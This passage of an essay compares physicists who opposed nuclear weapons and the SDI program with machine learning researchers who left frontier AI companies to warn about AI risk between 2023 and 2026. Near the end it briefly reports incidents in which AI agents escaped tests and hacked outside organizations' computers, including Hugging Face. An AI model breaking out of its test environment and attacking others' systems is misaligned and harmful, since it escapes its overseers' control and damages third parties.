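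The organizers announced their results on May 13, 1986. According to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*, 3,700 faculty members had signed along with the graduate students, including majorities in 59 physics departments. Kogut said that 57 percent had signed at the top twenty departments.

Many signers thought the program was foolish. NZPA-Reuter's *Scientists vow to spurn 'star wars'* quoted the Princeton physicist Philip Anderson, a Nobel laureate, as saying it made "no sense from any point of view". Kogut wrote in *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program* that the overriding reason to say no was that SDI would make nuclear war more likely while offering "only imaginary protection". David Mermin, who had supervised Wright's thesis, told Physics Today that every application for funding would convey to Congress a scientific endorsement of "Reagan's dangerous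 fantasy", whatever disclaimers came with it. He also worried that so much military money would make university research less open. As in the fight over the May-Johnson bill, scientists had both moral and professional reasons to object.

Dislike of Reagan only partly explains physicists' opposition to SDI. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed SDI, paid a polling firm to interview 549 randomly chosen members of the American Physical Society. Respondents called SDI a step in the wrong direction by 54 percent to 29. But 47 percent approved of Reagan's general performance, and more of them supported than opposed the Trident submarine and the cruise missile. They also favored basic laboratory research on SDI by 77 percent to 21. The boycott therefore went further than most physicists' opinions did, though a physicist could support laser research and still refuse to help promote the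 program.

Some people gave up very little by signing. James Ionson, the program's chief scientist, told the Los Angeles Times that the vast majority of signers worked in fields unrelated to SDI (*Scientists' 'Star Wars' Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program*, 1986). He had an interest in saying so, but a cosmologist would have had little use for laser funding. Signers with other Pentagon grants took some risk. Donald Hicks, a senior defense official, had told the Senate that he was not particularly interested in funding outspoken critics of the department's aims, "even for basic research".

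Scientists at industrial and government laboratories had more to lose by pledging to refuse SDI funding. They seldom controlled where their funding came from, so keeping the pledge might have meant resigning. About a dozen of them therefore sponsored a letter that asked Congress to limit SDI to exploratory research but did not ask anyone to turn down money.

The boycott could not leave the program short of researchers, because it had received 3,000 unsolicited research proposals in the first months of 1986 and could fund only a tenth of them. But the organizers also wanted to withhold scientists' endorsement, and it was hard to tell Congress that a department supported the program when most of its faculty had joined the boycott.

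Jack Ruina, who had warned Soviet scientists about missile defense in 1964, disliked the boycott even though he shared the signers' view of SDI. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, he urged extreme caution about putting pressure on colleagues. His concern was reasonable, since signers were asked to recruit others, and a graduate student might find it awkward to be the only one in a department who had not signed.

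Veterans of the bomb project were on both sides of the debate over missile defense. Frederick Seitz, who had written with Bethe in 1946 that other countries would soon have the bomb, led a new committee that supported SDI. John Wheeler, the leading physicist at wartime Hanford, joined him.

Gronlund thinks expert opposition hurt SDI politically and helps explain why President Clinton canceled it in 1993. The opposition must have helped, but the Soviet Union, whose missiles SDI was meant to stop, had dissolved more than a year before the cancellation.

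### The Cornell students

Physics Today's *Arms Control Experts Blend Idealism and Technical Know-How* (1999) describes how Gronlund and Wright left physics research for weapons policy. As an undergraduate in California, Gronlund joined a group of young physicists who were teaching themselves about nuclear weapons, and one of them told her to look up Wright when she got to Cornell. In 1981 Wright had seen *The Day After Trinity*, a documentary about the Manhattan Project. It had "a very strong effect" on him, and he started going to the library to find out what was going on.

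Von Hippel attributes the Cornell students' activism to Bethe's example. Wright partly supports this, saying that Bethe, Gottfried and Robert Wilson had given the department a reputation for speaking out on military policy, so there was "a certain amount of acceptance" for the boycott. Wilson regretted having stayed at Los Alamos, and his guilt may have made activism easier for students who felt no guilt themselves. But Gronlund was interested before she reached Cornell, and Wright gave the credit to a film, so Bethe's example probably did more to sustain the students' activism than to start it.

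They also needed jobs in the field. Wright spent two years at the Harvard center on a fellowship designed to retrain people from other fields in security policy, and Gronlund did postdoctoral work in arms control at MIT. In 1992 the Union of Concerned Scientists advertised a rare permanent post. Wright and Gronlund, by then a couple, applied together and offered to split it. George Lewis, a physicist friend from Cornell, also moved into arms control.

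Both were drawn to the work because it mattered to society, and neither spoke of atonement. They found that a physicist could model a North Korean missile from published data, which astonished people without scientific training. Asked about the future, Wright said he might change fields if a more important problem came up or the funding ran out, which would be harder to say for someone trying to atone.

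### The veterans' last appeals

In 1995, fifty years after Hiroshima, Bethe called on scientists in all countries to stop creating, developing, improving and manufacturing nuclear weapons, as well as chemical and biological ones. He said governments might take a long time to agree, but individual scientists could influence them by withholding their skills.

Bethe had once excused his work on the hydrogen bomb by saying that if he didn't do it, someone else would. The same argument would excuse every weapons designer he was now addressing. He may have changed his mind, or he may have thought refusal makes sense only when enough people refuse together. He did not say he had been wrong to build the atomic bomb. The war that justified it was over, and so was the Cold War, so he could ask young scientists to refuse weapons work without condemning his own.

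Rotblat, who shared that year's Nobel Peace Prize with the Pugwash conferences, repeated Bethe's call in his Nobel lecture. According to Scientific American, he also quoted Solly Zuckerman's opinion that the technician, rather than the commander in the field, "is at the heart of the arms race". If so, it makes sense to appeal to technicians. Rotblat proposed that scientists take a voluntary oath like doctors' Hippocratic oath, ideally at the start of their careers. He mentioned a version by the American student branch of Pugwash, in which signers promised not to use their education for any purpose intended to harm people or the environment.

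Scientists had proposed such oaths before. Lemarchand (2010), in *Ciencia para la paz y en beneficio de la humanidad*, describes one that came out of a disarmament meeting in Buenos Aires in April 1988. The organizers were Argentine physics students aged 19 to 23, too young to have had any part in building the bomb. The university's science faculty used the oath at graduation ceremonies for more than twenty years. Lemarchand also surveyed earlier and later proposals and found that new oaths appeared fastest around 1986, when the world had the most nuclear warheads, about 70,000. This suggests that the people proposing them were responding more to the current danger than to the memory of Hiroshima, though antinuclear protest in general was strong in those years.

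An oath against intending harm would not have kept Rotblat out of the Manhattan Project, because he joined to prevent the bomb's use and could have sworn the oath sincerely. He also did not need an oath to leave the project later.

### The decline after the Cold War

Physicists outside government probably had their greatest influence in the late 1980s. The United States and the Soviet Union had agreed in 1974 to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, but they could not agree on how to measure the yields. The Soviets wanted to use distant seismic readings, while the Americans wanted to measure the shock wave directly with a cable in a shaft next to the bomb. Von Hippel, Velikhov, Thomas Cochran and the Soviet physicist Roald Sagdeev proposed that each country explode a bomb while teams from both countries measured it both ways. The governments did this in 1988, the seismic method worked,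 and both countries ratified the 1974 treaty in 1990.

Gronlund credits a few scientists with the ratification. They solved a real problem, though the two governments could have found another to argue about if they had wanted to. *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms*, published in Physics Today in July 2026, is a firsthand account of the period by three participants.

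After the Cold War, many of these activists turned to other things. Mian and colleagues say that the public became less worried, and that attention moved from American weapons to the security of nuclear material in the former Soviet Union. New members of Congress, who had not lived through the freeze campaign, had other concerns. Control of nuclear policy returned to the weapons laboratories, the contractors and the members of Congress whose districts depended on them. *A US-centric History of Physicists’ Nuclear Disarmament Advocacy* (von Hippel, 2023) dates this return to 1999.

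Jorge Hirsch, a physicist at the University of California, San Diego, gave a different explanation in *E = mc^2, ΔH = D(H* (2005). He wrote that younger physicists did not feel called to the issue because they had no personal experience of nuclear weapons being used. This explanation can't be complete, because Gronlund and Wright had no such experience either. But they had grown up with an arms race, and Reagan's buildup was in the news while they were students. The present danger seems to have mattered more than memories of 1945.

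Money may also have kept people quiet. In 2021 the Defense Department had about $17 billion for science and technology research, twice the budget of the National Science Foundation. The Scientific American essay points out that one of the department's fellowships, which has gone to more than 4,000 graduate students, asks applicants to connect their skills with a military interest. But physicists also depended heavily on Pentagon money in 1986, and thousands signed the pledge anyway.

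### The Physicists Coalition

In January 2020, Prager, Fetter and colleagues (2020) announced the Physicists Coalition for Nuclear Threat Reduction. Stewart Prager is a Princeton physicist, and Steve Fetter had studied in Feld and Tsipis's program at MIT. Von Hippel was another founder. The American Physical Society sponsored the coalition, Princeton housed it, and it began work that September.

In the coalition's first year, twelve arms control experts gave online colloquiums at 60 university physics departments and one national laboratory. Most of the universities were in districts or states represented on the congressional armed services committees, which deal with nuclear weapons budgets. The coalition had more than 400 members by May 2021.

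Its first campaign asked Congress to support extending New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, and to remove $10 million for preparing new nuclear tests. About 250 members contacted congressional offices some 400 times in total. The campaign achieved both goals, but the members were a small part of a larger effort, and a new president who wanted the extension took office in January 2021.

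The coalition's membership reached about 850 in August 2022 (Johnson, *Physicists Coalition for Nuclear Threat Reduction Touts Achievements*, 2022) and was over 1,200 by July 2024 (*Nuclear danger is growing. Physicists of the world, unite*, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024). The most recent figure, which Prager gave in October 2024, is about 1,500 (*Physicists Against the Bomb*, Peace Magazine, 2024). The American Physical Society alone had 55,000 members in 2021, so the coalition had recruited at most a few percent of physicists. Prager says that many physicists care only about their research. Roohi Dalal, a young astronomer and former coalition fellow, was more hopeful and saw growing interest in ethics among scientists her age.

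The coalition has also looked abroad. In October 2023 physicists from 20 countries met in Trieste, where they debated whether physicists can ethically work on nuclear weapons at all. In 2026 the coalition's host at Princeton, the Program on Science and Global Security, brought 18 people from 10 countries to its annual school on research with both civilian and military uses. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Interdisciplinary Group to Develop New Strategies for Reducing the Nuclear Threat* (2025) announced a group that included psychologists and specialists in social movements, which suggests that its organizers thought reducing the threat would take more than physics.

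New START expired on February 5, 2026, at the end of the five-year extension that had been the coalition's first success. Common Dreams' *Eliminating Nuclear Weapons* put the world's arsenals at about 12,187 warheads that year.

### Whether responsibility can pass to people who took no part

Hirsch wrote that physicists bear a special responsibility because a physicist discovered that mass is a form of energy, and physicists discovered fission and fusion, were the main actors in the Manhattan Project, and have worked on nuclear weapons ever since. He thought chemists should worry about chemical weapons, biologists about biological ones, and physicists about the weapons "that their profession created".

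The history is less tidy than this division of labor suggests. Otto Hahn, who helped discover fission, was a chemist, as were Urey, Seaborg and several others who gave warnings. If professions inherit responsibility for what their members made, chemists and engineers should bear a large share of the responsibility for the bomb. Hirsch also wrote that he could see no point at which anyone could have stopped the chain of events from Einstein's equation to today's arsenals. If he was right, nobody is to blame for it, and physicists have no guilt to pass on.

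Guilt requires an act of one's own, and so does the agent-regret of Williams's lorry driver. The driver's daughter can be sorry that a child died, but she can't regret having killed the child. People do, however, take pride in things they had no part in. A physicist who is proud to belong to the profession of Einstein and Bohr would be inconsistent to say that Hiroshima has nothing to do with her, though it doesn't follow that she must make a career of arms control.

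Institutions can pass on obligations more directly, because they outlive their members and can keep promises. CERN, the European physics laboratory, is barred by its 1954 convention from work for military requirements. The Science Council of Japan promised in 1950 never to do research for war, and reaffirmed that promise in 2017. Altmann, Amaldi and colleagues (2025), in *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses at universities*, defend such rules against European governments that want civilian laboratories to do more military research. When the directors of DESY, a German physics laboratory, opened a discussion in 2024 about dropping its civilian-only rule, opponents at the laboratory started a petition. Unlike guilt, such a rule applies to new staff who have done nothing wrong, but a later generation can also vote to change it.

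The coalition's founders claimed less than Hirsch did. Mian, Prager and von Hippel asked why today's physicists should have a special responsibility, and conceded, "We did not invent the atomic bomb". They added that few American physicists outside the weapons laboratories have much to do with nuclear weapons, that anyone can understand how destructive thousands of warheads would be, and that many other citizens understand the ethics as well or better. Physicists do have some extra knowledge and a good deal of credibility. The three physicists' local peace group brings them to meetings with members of Congress as its "experts".

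Prager went beyond this modest position in 2024, when he told Peace Magazine that physicists had "played a role in inventing nuclear weapons" and still help to develop and maintain them, so they have a responsibility to speak up. This is close to Hirsch's view. Prager's second reason, that physicists still work on the weapons, is better than his first, because a physicist who designs warheads today is responsible for that work whatever happened in 1945. That responsibility does not extend to an astronomer, although both belong to the same profession.

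Credibility is a sound reason to speak, because a person whom officials will listen to can do more good than one they ignore. It is also the one thing later physicists clearly inherited from the bomb's makers, "perhaps more than we deserve", as the founders put it. But people can also trust a physicist on matters that physics doesn't cover. In 2005 Hirsch argued well that nuclear reactions release over a million times more energy than chemical ones, and that calling both nuclear and chemical weapons "weapons of mass destruction" is misleading. He then predicted with near certainty that the United States would soon use a nuclear weapon against Iran, which did not happen. His training helped him with the argument but not with the prediction. The Physicists Coalition for Nuclear Threat Reduction describes its members in its own slides as "citizen-scientists" who are not experts, and they ought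 to tell Congress the same.

That leaves the duty to inform the public, which never depended on having built anything. Pauling relied on it in 1957, and so did Wright and Gronlund when they calculated what a missile could do. The duty is smaller than it was in 1945, when only a few hundred people knew of the danger. Anyone can now read about nuclear weapons, and a physicist who has not studied them has little to add. Physicists who have studied them can still tell the public whether a defense would work or whether a state could hide a test.

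## Machine learning researchers who turned to governance, 2023 to 2026

Machine learning researchers build programs that learn from examples instead of following rules written by a person. In 2023 some of the most eminent researchers began to warn the public about where their work was leading. Over the next three years, employees of the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, joined them. Most of these people had helped to build what they were worried about, unlike the young physicists who boycotted Star Wars. They explained themselves in interviews, essays and resignation letters, and very few said they felt guilty.

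### Stuart Russell's early warning

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, turned to the risks of advanced AI about a decade before most of his colleagues. He and Peter Norvig wrote the textbook from which a generation of students learned AI, and its first edition, in the mid-1990s, included a short discussion of what might happen if the field succeeded. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell recalls arguing in a 2013 public talk that the arrival of superintelligent AI, meaning AI much better than people at nearly every kind of thinking, would be the biggest event in the future of humanity. In 2016 he founded a research center at Berkeley on keeping such systems under human control.

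Stuart Russell likes to tell the story of Leo Szilard to AI researchers who are sure that nobody will build a dangerous machine in their lifetimes. In a speech in September 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". Szilard read about the speech and came up with the idea of a nuclear chain reaction within a day.

He does admit to a scientific mistake. His field had defined a good machine as one that achieves whatever objective people give it. He came to think this was the wrong aim, because people cannot write down everything they care about, and a very capable machine would pursue what they had written. Teaching students a bad definition gives someone a reason to correct it, but it is not a wrong that calls for atonement.

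### What Hinton regretted

Geoffrey Hinton began working on neural networks, programs loosely modeled on the brain, as a graduate student in 1972. He joined Google in 2013, when it bought his company for $44 million. On May 1, 2023, *The New York Times* reported that he had left and that a part of him regretted his life's work. He told the newspaper it was hard to see how to keep bad actors from misusing AI. He consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have" (Prakash, 2023, *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google*). The headline of Prakash's article left out "a part of him" and said that Hinton regretted his life's work.

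In December 2024, when Hinton was in Stockholm to collect the Nobel Prize in physics, reporters asked him about AI safety. He said he had no "guilty regret", which he defined as regret for doing something you knew at the time you shouldn't do. CKPG Today's *Nobel recipient Geoffrey Hinton wishes he thoughts of AI safety sooner* (2024) quotes him as saying that in the same circumstances he "would do the same again". He also thought superintelligence would come sooner than he had expected, perhaps in five to 20 years, and said, "I wish I'd thought about safety earlier."

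Hinton's definition closely matches guilt in the strict sense. His two statements are therefore compatible, because a person can wish his work had turned out differently without thinking he was wrong to do it. Bernard Williams's lorry driver feels the same way about the child. When Hinton began as a graduate student in 1972, neural networks could do very little, and in 2023 he said that until quite recently he had thought general-purpose AI was 20 to 50 years away. It would be odd to blame him for not foreseeing chatbots when he started.

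Hinton's wish that he had thought about safety earlier is harder to classify. It is a mild self-criticism that fits his years at Google much better than his years as a student. People can be at fault for not asking a question. Feynman thought he was, because he hadn't reconsidered his work on the bomb after Germany's defeat, but Hinton didn't criticize himself that strongly.

He has been fairly consistent since then. He told BBC *Newsnight* that it made him "very sad" to have put his life into something so dangerous, which people weren't taking seriously enough. In the same interview he denied regretting his part and said that AI "would have been developed without me". The Indian Express's *'They will wipe us out'* reports both remarks, though its headline again describes him as regretting his life's work. His bleakest judgment, that "it might be that we would have been better off never developing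 it", is about the result of the work rather than his own conduct. He made that remark to *The Guardian* in October 2026, according to Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'*.

His departure from Google also reveals less about his conscience than the first reports suggested. He was 75, and in a *Financial Times* interview summarized in Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Tεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2025), he said he had left mainly to retire and that fear of retaliation had mattered less. He did value being free to talk about the risks.

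Hinton has used that freedom often. On September 16, 2026, he addressed a briefing on AI for senators at the Capitol, according to WBUR's *The 'godfather' of AI on where the technology is headed* (2026). He has also called for an independent authority that would have to approve AI models before their release, as the American drug regulator approves medicines. In a documentary released that autumn, he said he feels a duty to continue because his reputation makes him a spokesman and he ought to use all of it for this cause, according to Știrile ProTV's *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale”, Geoffrey Hinton*. He based this duty on the fact that people listen to him, which they do largely because of the work that led to the danger, and he did not mention having caused that danger.

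### Bengio's change of mind

Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Hinton and Yann LeCun. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking AI companies to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. Hinton did not sign it. That summer Bengio and Russell both testified before a Senate subcommittee about the dangers of AI.

Bengio examined his own motives most closely in an August 2023 essay on the psychology of AI researchers who confront catastrophic risk. He wrote that for most of his career he had not thought about harmful uses of his research, because the results seemed so far from human abilities and the work was purely academic. He now thought this short-sighted. He had known the arguments about losing control of AI but had not paid them enough attention. He suspected the reason was partly emotional, since researchers want to feel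 good about their work and look for grounds to dismiss anyone who says it is dangerous.

Bengio's explanation comes nearer to self-blame than anything Hinton has said. It is closer to an admission of negligence than of guilt in the strict sense, because he didn't claim to have known better and carried on anyway. The explanation is a little too convenient as an argument, because it also applies to people who haven't changed their minds, so any researcher who disagrees with him can be told that he is protecting his self-esteem. But Bengio applied it first to himself, and he had more to lose by it than most.

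In spring 2023 the BBC quoted Yoshua Bengio as saying that he felt lost. He has since chaired an international scientific report on AI safety, which governments commissioned to give themselves a common account of the evidence. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build an AI that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals, and that could check the plans of systems that do. The report is governance work, but LawZero mostly does laboratory research, so Bengio is still in his old profession with a different aim. He often says that he does this for his children and his grandson, a motive that parents outside the field could share and that has nothing to do with remorse.

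### The right to warn

Hinton, Bengio and Russell could speak freely because no frontier developer employed them, but it was harder for people inside the companies. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees published a letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven came from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and two from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

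They argued that the companies knew a great deal about the abilities and risks of their systems and had little obligation to tell governments any of it. Until that changed, employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account. But confidentiality agreements kept them quiet, and whistleblower laws mostly cover reports of illegal acts, while much of what worried them was legal. They asked the companies to let staff criticize them over risks, to set up an anonymous way to reach boards and regulators, and not to punish people who went public after other routes had failed.

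The signers felt a duty to inform and asked for protection in doing so. They did not say whether they had been wrong to work on AI, and some of them were still working on it.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, was the best-known signer. He resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to disparage it. Kokotajlo refused, though he expected to lose shares worth about 85 percent of his family's wealth. After the press reported this, OpenAI said it would not take back shares that people had already earned. He therefore lost far less than he expected, but his willingness to give up the shares is better evidence of how strongly he felt. He then founded a nonprofit that forecasts how AI will develop.

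### Who left, and where they went

Seven of the employees who resigned between 2024 and 2026 have said publicly, at least in part, why they left. Their jobs and where they went next differ more than press reports of an exodus suggest.

| Person | Work at the company | Left | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Governance research, OpenAI | April 2024 | Founded a forecasting nonprofit |
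| Mrinank Sharma | Head of safeguards research, Anthropic | February 2026 | Writing and the study of poetry |
| Zoë Hitzig | Research, OpenAI | February 2026 | Criticized OpenAI in *The New York Times* |
| Joe Benton | Safety research, Anthropic | August 2026 | METR, which evaluates AI systems independently |
| Shaya Zarkesh | Research, then head of a research infrastructure team, Anthropic | About August 2026 | Open letter to former colleagues |
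| Jacob Coxon | Training of new models, OpenAI and Anthropic | September 2026 | Public testimony; plans to join a nonprofit |
| David Robinson | Safety reports and safety rules, OpenAI | October 2026 | Essay calling for stricter standards |

Only Kokotajlo and Benton are known to have moved to organizations that work on governance or oversight. Kokotajlo and Robinson had already been working on governance, if that includes company rules. Few, if any, of the researchers listed here built powerful models, came to fear them and then took a job in policy. Coxon fits this description best but had not chosen an employer by late November.

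Sharma gave the vaguest reasons. In the letter he posted on February 9, he wrote that "the world is in peril" and that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) points out that he did not say why he was leaving. His words could reflect guilt or just tiredness. He left to write, so he does not belong among the researchers who turned to governance.

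Hitzig, who resigned two days later, was much more specific. She had "deep reservations" about OpenAI's plans for advertising and thought ChatGPT could be used to manipulate people who confided in it. Her complaint was about a business decision and did not depend on superintelligence being developed.

### The people who signed and stayed

In July 2026 employees of the frontier developers published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", with more than 1,100 signatures. Financial Express (2026) counted 1,386 by September. The signers wrote that society might need "the option to buy time" to deal with new risks and strengthen oversight. Because competition made it very hard for any company to slow down alone, they asked the United States government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together.

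Signing carried little risk for them. Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei signed, as did four of his co-founders, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. A junior researcher who signs alongside her boss is in no danger, unlike the Chicago scientists whom the Army sorted into lists after Szilard's petition. The statement is good evidence that concern was common inside the companies, but it reveals little about how much anyone would give up for it.

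It also sounds better coming from the junior researcher, who really can't slow the industry down. Amodei and Pachocki help run two of the few companies that could, and their request for an outside referee would be more persuasive if their own firms had been slowing down. In an essay called "An Alien Mind", Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved the safety problems well enough to go on "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". A few days later, OpenAI told reporters that on August 28 it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one. Both companies had, however, paused some of their training that summer while they investigated incidents in which their models had broken out of tests and into other organizations' computers.

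### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon's former colleague Will DePue called him a "normal researcher". Coxon had won a silver and a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, studied mathematics at Cambridge and worked in commodities. He joined OpenAI in 2023 to work on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text, images and code. In May 2026 he moved to Anthropic, which he thought was more open about safety, but he quit four months later.

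According to Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?*, he changed his mind because models were getting better at mathematics faster than he had expected, and because several hundred OpenAI agents (models that act on their own over many steps) had escaped from a test that July and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He took his worries to his managers and considered moving to a safety job, but decided against it because "even working on safety at Anthropic felt like being complicit in the race". Before leaving, he talked it over with Kokotajlo, who told him he was doing the right thing.

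Coxon announced his resignation on X on September 8. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces the whole thread. Coxon wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". By "self-improving" he meant AI that designs its own more capable successors. He also wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

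He went on to do what the atomic scientists had done in Washington, on a smaller scale. On October 5 he testified at a New York City Council hearing, where he called the companies extremely reckless and said that a start-up mentality might suit a photo-sharing app but not AI. News.at's *KI-Experte erneuert Warnung vor "Auslöschung der Menschheit"* (2026) has the fullest account. In November he said that he would ideally do safety research but there wasn't time, and that "it's a political problem now, not a technical problem".

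Coxon gave up Anthropic shares that he had not yet earned, ten weeks before the company went public at a value of $1.5 trillion. He kept his stake in OpenAI. At Stanford on November 9, he called the stake "blood money" and explained why he still had it: "I like money, bro." After a few days of ridicule, he promised to give all of it to AI safety organizations. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reports these events.

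Coxon's promise came after the mockery, so it is weak evidence of remorse. The phrase "blood money" is more interesting because people use it for money they think they earned by doing harm, and "complicit" also implies wrongdoing. No other employee in this group has used language so close to guilt. But Coxon said he could not bear to continue. He hasn't said he knew he was doing wrong during his years at OpenAI, and by his account the worry grew slowly.

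### Benton and Robinson

Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team in late August, less than two weeks before Coxon resigned. He had planned to take his time explaining why, but Coxon's posts made him do it sooner. His main complaint in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) was that outsiders could not see what was happening. A company could lose control of its systems, he wrote, "without the public ever knowing". He wanted companies to disclose how fast their models were improving, report accidents and near misses, and submit to independent assessments. He also noted that companies could be breaking antitrust law if they agreed with each other to restrain themselves.

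Benton's reasoning is based on the duty to inform, which he has made his job. He doesn't apologize for his years at Anthropic, where he worked on safety anyway, and he says the company's better record on accidents is partly luck.

David Robinson worked at OpenAI for three and a half years. He oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches and led the drafting of the Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-OpenAI engineer says AI needs layers of safety, like nuclear plants*. In October he resigned and wrote in *The Atlantic* that the company's culture was broken. He thought a frontier developer should work like a nuclear plant or a busy airport, with enough backup systems that one tired mechanic can't cause a disaster.

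Asked what had brought him into AI, Robinson said in WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026) that he had thought they were building useful tools that would help people manage their calendars and make plans, and ultimately "help us to be more human". He still thought OpenAI's habit of releasing products and learning from the results had worked well for chatbots, but that it did not work for systems that could break into a power grid. On this account, neither he nor the company had been wrong at the start, but the company had not changed along with its product. He wanted the government to insist on proper safeguards. OpenAI replied that it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

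Punto Informatico's *Ha scritto i report sulla sicurezza di OpenAI, poi se n'è andato* lists three more people who left Google DeepMind after Coxon's resignation: Robert O'Callahan, Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels. The people now warning about AI did help create the problem, a complaint the article also raises, but that doesn't discredit their warnings. Robinson, for example, knows where OpenAI's safety procedures are weak because he wrote some of them.

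### The replaceability excuse

Hinton said that if he hadn't done the work, somebody else would have. He called this "the normal excuse", and he seems to have known it offered little comfort. If it is true, refusing would not have prevented the result. That matters to someone deciding whether to give up a career, because the sacrifice would achieve very little. It also means that no one person can be blamed for the whole outcome.

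The fact that someone else would have done the work does not show that the work was all right. If two men each agree to shoot a third, neither can plead that the other would have done it. Bernard Williams made the point in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973) with the case of George, an unemployed chemist who is offered a job researching chemical and biological weapons. George hates the idea, but if he refuses, the job will go to a man who will pursue the research with much more zeal. If only results count, George should take the job. Williams thought this left out something important, that George would be the one doing the research. Coxon's refusal of a safety job at Anthropic looks like George's case, because he might have done some good there but did not want to be part of it.

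Even someone who judges actions only by their results can answer the excuse that "somebody else would have" done it, because dropping out can delay a system that will be built anyway. Suppose a company with no rivals would take ten years to build a dangerous system, and two companies racing each other would take six. Either could truthfully say that if it dropped out, the other would still build the system. But the other would then have no one to race, and the world would have four more years to prepare. Each company is the "somebody else" in its rival's excuse, so each excuse can be true on its own even though the two companies together cause the entire four-year speedup.

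The numbers are invented, and with five companies in the race, one withdrawal might gain only a few months. One engineer leaving Anthropic, which has 5,300 employees, might gain a few hours. So the excuse gets better as more companies join the race. But when everybody has that excuse, nobody stops, which is a good reason to seek an agreement that binds all the companies, as the signers of "Pacing the Frontier" did.

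Hinton thinks superintelligence is coming too soon for the safety research to be done in time. If so, anyone who brought it closer made a difference. He is also a poor example of a replaceable scientist. In his Nobel lecture he described how, between 2006 and 2011, his students and a few other groups took the field from believing that deep neural networks would never work to seeing that they could. Somebody else would probably have shown this eventually, but it might have taken years longer. He has a much better defense for that period than the excuse that someone else would have done the work, because he did not know where it would lead.

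Researchers who stayed at the frontier developers in 2026 can't use that defense. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on getting AI systems to do what people intend, known as alignment science, agreed with Coxon after he resigned. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent, and said that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees were more concerned. Marks said that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

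That last reason resembles the replaceability excuse but is a stronger claim. Hinton said his absence would have made no difference, whereas people who stay at Anthropic because of its competitors think their absence would make things worse. Benton described the position from the inside as a choice between stopping, which would let less conscientious people take their place, and going on, which would risk taking part in enormous harm. For a safety researcher this is a serious argument for staying, since a company that loses its most worried employees doesn't become more careful. It is a weaker argument for a pretraining researcher like Coxon, whose work made the models more powerful regardless of the values of whoever was in charge.

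Coxon rejected the assumption that the race would go on whatever he did. He asked researchers whether they should put their heads down "because 'it's happening anyway'", or use the moment to call for different conditions. He thought the attack on Hugging Face had made an agreement between the American companies more likely. The belief that a race is inevitable becomes self-fulfilling if enough people hold it. The Week's *Anthropic* quotes the journalist Charlie Warzel making a similar complaint that the industry's leaders present their own choices as unstoppable.

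Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024 and worked on training models to operate computers. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026), published on November 26, he wrote that the company at first doubted whether it should do capabilities research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up. By the time he left, he wrote, it wanted to push toward AI that improves itself and had dropped its commitment to pause on its own under certain conditions. Each step was easy to justify to people who believed that the world would be safer with Anthropic ahead.

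Zarkesh objected that this belief depends on a low opinion of everyone else. If OpenAI's leaders share Anthropic's fears, Anthropic has less reason to race them, and its employees have less reason to be proud of their work. The employees therefore have a motive to keep thinking badly of their rivals, which makes an agreement harder to reach. Zarkesh thought he had engaged in this motivated reasoning himself and saw how much only after he left the company.

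He may be too hard on the company. He also credits it with letting in outside evaluators, delaying its next large training run and moving many researchers from capabilities to safety, none of which a firm that cared only about winning would have done. The bias he describes also doesn't show that Anthropic is wrong about its rivals. Hinton, who has no stake in the race between them, told *The Guardian* that he did not trust OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, at all.

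Zarkesh's letter is one of the few documents in which an engineer asks whether his own work did harm. He found it "deeply unsettling" to consider that work he had been proud of might have left the world worse off. He regrets a result that he did not intend and is not sure happened. He asked his former colleagues to trust their competitors enough to slow down with them, but did not conclude that Anthropic should close. As an example, he pointed to OpenAI's recent decision to publish figures on how well its models had learned from their training data. The companies had always guarded such figures closely, and OpenAI had no promise that the others would publish theirs.

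## How the two groups' motives compare

Hinton, Bengio and the employees who resigned are a small group whom reporters covered because they were famous or left dramatically, so they are a poor guide to what most machine learning researchers feel. Several teams have surveyed many more researchers about worries and responsibility, though none seems to have asked whether they felt guilty.

### What surveys of researchers found

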